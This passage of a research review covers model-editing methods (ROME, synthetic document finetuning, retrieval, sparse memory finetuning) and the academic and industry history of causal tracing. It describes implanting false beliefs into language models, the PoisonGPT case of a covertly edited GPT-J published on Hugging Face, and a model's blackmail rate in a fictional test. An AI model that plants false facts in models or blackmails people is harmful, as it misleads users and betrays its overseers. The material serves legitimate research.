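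The training text seems to matter more. When the researchers kept 40,000 texts but replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of the universe context, the model answered direct questions about as well as before but did much worse on indirect ones. ROME fits its value vector to one statement preceded by random snippets, which is even less varied than a set of paraphrases.

### What the documents cost

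A ROME edit of GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds. The 40,000 documents used to teach a model one fact contain about 20 million tokens, and generating them cost roughly $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku or $16 with a cheaper OpenAI model. At those prices, generating documents for 1,000 facts would cost between $16,000 and $80,000, not counting the cost of training. Plausible facts need fewer documents, since training typically began to instil a fact somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

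The method also has a specificity problem. A model trained only on documents about one topic tends to bring that topic up. Slocum and colleagues implanted a false approval history for the ALS drug Relyvrio, and one model then offered the drug as an example when asked how regulators assess treatments for rare diseases. To counter this, they mixed web pages into the training data and put a fixed marker at the start of every synthetic document, without training the model to predict the marker. The model then learns to bring up the topic after the marker, which ordinary conversations don't contain. These changes greatly reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

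Some of these models also often revealed the implanted fact when asked whether they held any surprising beliefs, probably because the synthetic documents repeatedly described it as surprising. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post that replicates some of Wang's results, describes measurement as the field's core problem because a model has many belief-like tendencies rather than a single belief to check.

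### From false facts to Claude's constitution

Wang and colleagues urged caution about using the method outside research. They worried that models might come to distrust what people tell them, and recommended telling any widely deployed model that it had been trained this way. About a year later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic had applied a set of training techniques, including synthetic documents, to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards.

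The documents describe Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants the model to have, or tell stories about AI systems that behave well. They don't implant false facts. In one experiment, training on them cut a model's rate of blackmail in a fictional scenario from 65% to 19%, and the benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) place a similar stage between pretraining and alignment training. They found that two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which statement of intended behaviour their earlier training had covered.

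Kutasov and colleagues also converted their documents into conversations and trained separate models on those. The documents taught the constitution's contents better. The researchers suspect that conversations can teach a model that its assistant character makes things up on a topic, whereas models already learn facts from documents during pretraining. They cite Slocum and colleagues for the same finding, but in those earlier experiments conversations worked as well as documents if the training covered the user's words along with the assistant's.

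This is good but incomplete evidence by the standard set earlier for superseding a method. Anthropic researchers, like ROME's users, wanted to implant a particular claim, and they took part in a direct comparison that favoured documents. But the comparison can't be why they chose documents, because Wang's procedure largely follows one from two earlier projects, the first published in 2024. Teaching a model its intended character is also a much broader task than correcting one fact, and neither account describes what Anthropic does in its products for the narrower task.

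### Looking the fact up

A company can also leave the model as it is and supply the fact when someone asks. The system searches a collection of documents or the web and adds the best-matching passages to the prompt, and the model answers from them. To change the fact, someone edits the document. Edits don't accumulate in the weights, and the model can cite the source of its answer.

This approach had already done better on editing benchmarks. Stating the new fact in the prompt scored best on ripple effects, and the retrieval method SCR kept working through long sequences of updates that made ROME fail.

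A model gives up a fact stated in its prompt more easily than one it learned in training, as the debates with Claude showed. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to make prompted facts persist. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 200 to 500 documents per fact, each with its fact stated in the system prompt, so that the model would learn to accept whatever facts appeared there. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model still abandoned the facts when someone challenged them over several turns. Models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact resisted such challenges better.

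This weakness matters less for most updates than it seems to, because Slocum and colleagues were implanting falsehoods, which had good arguments against them. Other sources will agree with a document that correctly reports who won last week's election, and the model should be able to drop the claim if the document is wrong.

A more serious limit is that retrieval works only if the search finds the document. In Slocum's experiments, every prompt included the fact. A real search for bakery maintenance costs would probably not return a page about baking temperatures, so the model would estimate the costs from what it already knew. Retrieval also makes every answer slower, and it doesn't achieve unlearning, since anyone who runs the model without the documents gets the old knowledge back.

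### Updating a few memory slots

Meta's researchers have worked on an approach that keeps new knowledge in the weights but confines it to a small part of them. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) starts from a model in which a memory layer replaces some of the MLP modules. Such a layer has a table of keys and values, typically with 1 million to 100 million entries in a model with billions of parameters. For each token, the model looks up a few entries, using between 0.0002% and 0.03% of the memory's parameters.

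Comparing a query with every key would be slow, so the layer splits each key into two halves. With 1,000 possible first halves and 1,000 second halves, 2,000 comparisons are enough to search a million combinations.

To teach the model something new, the researchers run a batch of the new text and count how often it reads each slot. They then train only the slots that this batch reads often and that pretraining text reads rarely, and freeze everything else. The scoring comes from document search, where it goes by the name TF-IDF. In its standard form, the score of slot $i$ is

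$$s_i = c_i \,\log\frac{N}{n_i}$$

where $c_i$ is the number of reads in the new batch and $n_i$ is how many of $N$ reference batches read the slot at all. Suppose the new batch reads slot A 50 times and slot B 20 times, but 900 of 1,000 reference batches also read A and only 10 read B. With natural logarithms, A scores about 5 and B about 92, so B gets the update.

ROME uses $C^{-1}$ for much the same purpose, to steer a change away from directions that ordinary text uses a lot. But ROME only reduces the disturbance to common keys, while a frozen slot doesn't change at all. Sparse memory fine-tuning also learns from ordinary text, so nobody has to reduce the new knowledge to a subject, relation and object. However, it needs a model with memory layers, while a ROME user can edit an existing model directly. It also doesn't guarantee that a particular statement will take effect, whereas ROME's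 constraint ensures that the chosen key produces the chosen value.

*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) reduces the first obstacle by adding memory layers to pretrained models. On two sets of factual questions, the models learned quickly and forgot little when only selected memory slots were updated. With full fine-tuning, they learned less and did much worse on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The study was not designed to rank memory slots against AlphaEdit, which also limits damage to old knowledge, so it's unclear which would do better on a long stream of single facts.

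### Where firms have used ROME-style edits

Researchers at Google, Baidu and Anthropic have all run ROME or related methods, but in the studies covered so far they were mainly testing the methods.

Adobe has gone further, but with images. An Adobe researcher co-wrote the 2020 paper that introduced the rank-one update for image generators. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), which cites both the ROME paper and Vig's mediation analysis, was mostly the work of an intern at Adobe Research. According to *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024), causal tracing worked on early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion but much less well on the newer SD-XL and DeepFloyd. The researchers found the relevant layers another way, but still calculated the edit with an exact formula. For some artistic styles, they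 could trace the knowledge to a few neurons and remove it by switching those off.

The best-known edited language model from a firm was meant as a warning. *PoisonGPT* describes how, in 2023, Huynh and Hardouin uploaded a version of GPT-J to the model-sharing site Hugging Face that gave a false answer about the first moon landing. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the problem. The AI Incident Database also recorded the incident.

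None of these projects describes a ROME-style edit in a language model that a company offers to customers. That is only weak evidence that no company makes such edits. A firm that corrects one wrong answer has little reason to announce it. If the edit removes private information, the firm has a reason to keep quiet, because comparing the weights before and after can reveal what was removed. Outsiders can't inspect the weights of closed models. Anyone can compare two releases of an open model, but ordinary retraining between them would probably hide a rank-one change.

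Anthropic's record shows that published research can be a misleading guide to practice. Its 2025 account advised care outside research, so someone who read only that could easily have concluded, wrongly, that synthetic documents would be used only in research.

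## Judging the debts by authors, funding, staff and software

Saying that causal tracing and ROME "came from academia" can mean that universities employed the researchers, that no company paid for the work, that the ideas were academic, or that university groups wrote the code. Each claim needs its own evidence, since some may be true of a paper and others false.

### Authors

The author list is the quickest thing to check, but an affiliation shows where someone worked at publication, which may not be where they did the research. The longer version of the 2020 mediation paper by Vig and colleagues has nine authors. Six give Harvard addresses, Yonatan Belinkov is at the Technion, Daniel Nevo is at Tel Aviv University, and the first author, Jesse Vig, is at Salesforce. A footnote adds that Vig did the work at the Palo Alto Research Center, a commercial laboratory that Xerox then owned. The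 shorter conference version had seven authors, and two people with Harvard College addresses joined later.

Most of the team was at Harvard, but one of the three lead authors worked for a company. Vig, of the Palo Alto Research Center, shares credit equally with Sebastian Gehrmann of Harvard and Belinkov. The center didn't build or sell large AI models.

ROME has a stronger claim to be purely academic. The paper by Meng and colleagues lists two researchers at MIT, one at Northeastern, one at the Technion and none at a company. A citation connects the two papers, as does Belinkov, the only author they share. However, the earlier work behind ROME includes David Bau's 2020 paper with an Adobe researcher.

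It is hard to tell how much a company had to do with the papers credited to it. The study that compared traces with edits has four authors. Been Kim and Asma Ghandeharioun worked at Google, and Mohit Bansal was at the University of North Carolina. The first author, Peter Hase, lists both institutions and did the work as a student researcher at Google. Google Research lists the paper among its own publications. Hase and colleagues also thank Kevin Meng and Bau for discussing the methods and conclusions with them. The critics therefore consulted the people they were criticizing, but this does not show that Meng and Bau agreed with the result.

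Hase's position was typical. Interns or fellows also led Google's comparison of noise with swapped subjects, Adobe's first study of text-to-image models and the test of AlphaEdit supervised at Anthropic. Such placements show that a company thought the question worth some time and computing power. They are weaker evidence that its permanent staff took up the method, because the person who knows it best may leave after a few months.

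### Money

The three university papers name quite different funders.

| Paper | Funders named |
|---|---|
| Mediation analysis (Vig and colleagues) | Siebel Fellowship; Harvard Mind, Brain, and Behavior Initiative |
| Causal abstraction (Geiger and colleagues, 2021) | Faculty research grants from Facebook and Google |
| ROME (Meng and colleagues) | Open Philanthropy; DARPA; Israel Science Foundation; Azrieli Foundation; Viterbi Fellowship at the Technion |

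Geiger and colleagues, who wrote the Stanford paper, were all known as academics, but the only funders they name are Facebook and Google, which paid for part of the research. Companies often make such grants to support a professor's work in general, so the funding doesn't show that either company asked for interchange interventions, let alone used them.

ROME's funding came from governments and charities. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a lot of work on AI risk, gave Meng, Bau and Belinkov a grant for AI alignment. On the project page, however, Meng and colleagues say they want to locate facts to understand large networks and to fix their mistakes. Both aims could serve alignment, but the ROME paper isn't about dangerous AI, as a reader who knew only the funder might expect it to be.

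The other large funder was DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, through one programme on explainable AI and another on AI systems that cope with unfamiliar situations. US contract numbers include the fiscal year of the award, and these two are from 2018 and 2020. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, so DARPA can't have signed the 2018 contract in order to find facts in GPT-2 XL. It paid for a broader line of research that later turned to language models.

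Acknowledgements are also incomplete. The ROME paper thanks Antonio Torralba, Martin Wattenberg and Bill Ferguson jointly for discussions, encouragement and financial support, without saying who provided which. None of them lists the models as support. OpenAI trained GPT-2 and released the weights that both the gender-bias experiments and ROME depended on. Vig's team also tested BERT from Google and RoBERTa from Facebook. University researchers had no comparable models, so company spending made this research possible even where no company gave a grant.

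### Citations in both directions

The ROME paper cites *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a 2021 paper from Anthropic, to support one part of its hypothesis, that attention in higher layers copies the recalled information to the last token. The project page lists it first among the works Meng and colleagues built on. The debt is limited, though, because causal tracing only requires running the model and replacing states, and ROME's formula comes from Bau's earlier work. Both procedures would have been possible without Anthropic's paper.

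Citations also show that ideas passed back and forth between Meng's group and Hase, not only from universities to companies. In 2021 Hase and others pointed out that tests of model editing were too easy, because the new answer was often one the model already considered likely. Meng and colleagues cite this as a reason for building CounterFact from false statements with low initial probability. In 2023 Hase's team at Google used CounterFact to test ROME.

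The next table lists seven papers with company involvement and the university work that each draws on. It doesn't cover everything they cite.

| Company work | University work | What for |
|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues (Google, 2023) | ROME and MEMIT | To test whether traces predict where edits work |
| *The Hydra Effect* (Google DeepMind, 2023) | CounterFact | As a source of factual prompts |
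| Zhang and Nanda (Google internship, 2023) | Causal tracing | To compare noise with real subjects |
| *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Adobe, 2023) | ROME and Vig's mediation analysis | To find and edit knowledge in image generators |
| AtP\* (Google DeepMind, 2024) | ROME | As an example of patching that restores clean states |
| *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Baidu, 2025) | ROME | To test edits with natural questions |
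| *Believe It or Not* (Anthropic fellowship, 2025) | AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME | As a rival to synthetic documents |

Four of the seven papers test the university methods, and one borrows only a dataset. Adobe's is the only one that applies the approach to a new kind of model. Raw citation counts don't distinguish between these uses, and a paper that cites ROME to show its weaknesses is poor evidence that the company relies on it. All seven papers deal with patching or editing, so the selection favours ROME and can't show how often company researchers in general acknowledge the university work.

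Hase's paper doesn't cite Geiger's work, although it is about causal methods for locating information in a network. The omission is understandable, because Hase and colleagues were testing a method whose original paper didn't cite Geiger either. But it shows how a missing citation can spread when later researchers take their references from the paper they are responding to.

Credit can also go to the wrong paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe note in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that Neel Nanda's popular 2022 guide to interpretability attributed activation patching to the ROME paper, although Vig's and Geiger's groups had both applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. Anyone counting citations in work that followed the guide would overestimate ROME's originality and underestimate the earlier papers.

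Much of the exchange left no formal citations. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, people in the mechanistic interpretability community shared most of their research on blogs, forums and chat servers and at invitation-only workshops until mid-2023. Some opposed publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. A missing citation from those years is therefore weak evidence that a researcher didn't know a method.

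### Where the people went

A researcher who changes jobs can bring a method into a company without citing anything. Affiliations on later papers are some first-hand evidence of such moves. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, August 2024) lists Bau at Northeastern and Belinkov at the Technion, the same affiliations they had when the ROME paper appeared. Arnab Sen Sharma, who joined the group for MEMIT, was also at Northeastern. So at least three of the five ROME and MEMIT authors were still at universities two years later.

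Another author of that survey, Samuel Marks, was at Anthropic. A year later he helped supervise the study in which synthetic documents implanted facts better than AlphaEdit did. The survey, which Marks wrote with two of ROME's authors, discusses both causal tracing and ROME. It would therefore be hard to argue that Anthropic's researchers ignored weight editing because they hadn't heard of it. But the connection doesn't show what influence it had, since Marks could have learned about ROME from the published paper.

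Some of the clearest moves were between companies. The researchers who started the "Circuits" article series at OpenAI in 2020 continued the work at Anthropic. Nanda co-authored Anthropic's 2021 paper and by 2023 was publishing with Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Vig went from the Palo Alto Research Center to Salesforce. These people could spread methods through industry without any new contribution from a university.

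Many newer researchers don't fit into either academia or industry. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the MATS training programme as a key way into the field since 2021 for people from outside machine learning. A MATS scholar may work on a company's question, with a company supervisor, while holding neither a university post nor a company job. Whether such a paper is classed as academic or industry work depends more on the sorting rule than on where its ideas came from.

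Even when a move is well documented, only the person's later papers or code can show that a method came along.

### Code

Shared code is stronger evidence, because software with no common source rarely matches line for line. *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)* contains a notebook for causal tracing, the editor itself and a suite of evaluations. It also explains how to add a competing editor, which requires a function that returns the edited model and the original weights, a settings file and one new line in a list of methods. This probably helped make ROME the standard comparison, since anyone with a new editor could test both in the same way.

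Google's code is the most direct evidence that a company used the university software. The repository for Hase's study is in Google's GitHub account, and the team built it on the MEMIT code, according to the documentation. This counts as adoption, though only for a scientific test, because people working at Google traced and edited models with the university group's tools.

Building on ROME's code guaranteed that Hase's team tested the real method and not a faulty copy, but any mistake in the original could affect both sets of results. The released code did use inconsistent keys, which later caused some edits to wreck a model.

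The academic group that wrote the ROME code also depended on industry. It built the editor for an industry model, and the code works only with models in the format used by the company Hugging Face. It also requires PyTorch, a software library that Facebook's researchers developed.

Popularity is a much worse guide. The ROME repository has 778 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, but a star doesn't show where the person who gave it works or whether they ever ran the code. Some of the stars may reflect interest in a well-known paper more than use of the software, because the documentation has evidently changed little since early 2022. It still describes a 20-billion-parameter model from EleutherAI as expected soon, although the ROME paper includes traces of that model.

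Bau's group at Northeastern has since worked on more general tools. NNsight is a library for reading and changing a model's internal states, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers run such experiments remotely on large open models. If a company's public code imported NNsight, that would be good evidence of use, much like Google's reliance on the MEMIT code. Download figures would not be good evidence, because they don't separate company staff from students. The absence of NNsight from a company's code would also mean little, because activation patching takes only a few lines of code and a company with its own computers has less need of a service like NDIF.

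### Competing histories

People who know the field have also written its history, and they disagree about where it starts. Saphra, at Harvard's Kempner Institute, and Wiegreffe, at the non-profit Ai2 and the University of Washington, describe two communities. One grew out of academic research on language and was studying the inside of neural language models by 2016. In 2018 it started its own workshop, BlackboxNLP, where Geiger's first paper on interchange interventions later appeared. The other began with computer vision. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in OpenAI's Circuits series. He later said he wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's answer.

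On Olah's account, the company work descends from vision research and hardly draws on the academic study of language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that his approach was new in vision, but argue that it was no longer new when the researchers turned to language models in 2021, because an academic community was already pursuing the same goals with similar methods. By 2023, academics were complaining in public. Belinkov wrote that one new paper failed to engage with about five years of earlier research, and others accused the newcomers of reinventing existing tools.

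The complaint is fair for activation patching, where the dates are clear, but less convincing for Anthropic's attribution graphs. The first Circuits article already aimed to explain neurons through the weights that connect them, and attribution graphs do something similar with learned features. That line of work can be explained without causal tracing, even though the researchers check their graphs by intervening on the model.

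The boundary between the communities has little to do with technique. Nanda's guide classed activation patching, but not ROME, as mechanistic interpretability, although he credited activation patching to the ROME paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers by their lead authors' backgrounds, which at least makes the social basis of the division explicit. But it also means that their history can't show where each method came from, so one has to go back to the individual papers for that.

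Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the academic side, so they have some interest in its getting more credit. But they thank Olah and Nanda, as well as Belinkov, for discussing the subject, and they rely on Olah's own statements to explain why he chose the term. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives much the same account and adds the other side's defence that detailed explanations of mechanisms gave deeper insight than earlier methods had. It also claims that academics haven't widely adopted the word "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe had reported the opposite a year earlier, and suggested that funding, students and free pizza were part of the attraction.

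Mueller and colleagues organize their history around causal interventions. They date the first hints of the current wave to 2017 and 2018, and credit Vig's 2020 paper with making the approach more widely popular. They cite Anthropic's 2021 paper only as one of several examples of what followed. They also have a stake in this history. They name five studies from 2017 to 2020 as leading up to or starting the current wave, and Bau or Belinkov, both coauthors of the survey, worked on three of them. This overlap doesn't make the history wrong, since the studies were early, but it is a reason to rely on the papers' dates more than on the survey authors' judgement of their influence.

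The verdict also depends on definitions. Mueller and colleagues call gradient approximations such as attribution patching technically not causal, because they estimate the effect of a change without making it. A history of causal methods using this definition could therefore omit attribution patching, which Google did most to scale. Some academics, including Geiger, want to reserve "mechanistic" for explanations that follow the whole path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this would exclude most of the early work that used the name. It would also exclude causal tracing, which identifies important states without explaining everything that happens between them.

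Mueller and colleagues trace the prehistory much further back, to the 1986 paper that popularized backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks. They suggest it was arguably the first study in mechanistic interpretability, because David Rumelhart and his co-authors examined each weight of a small network to see what rules it had learned. If that counts as the origin, then every method discussed here, including Anthropic's, came from academia, and academic origin no longer distinguishes one method from another.
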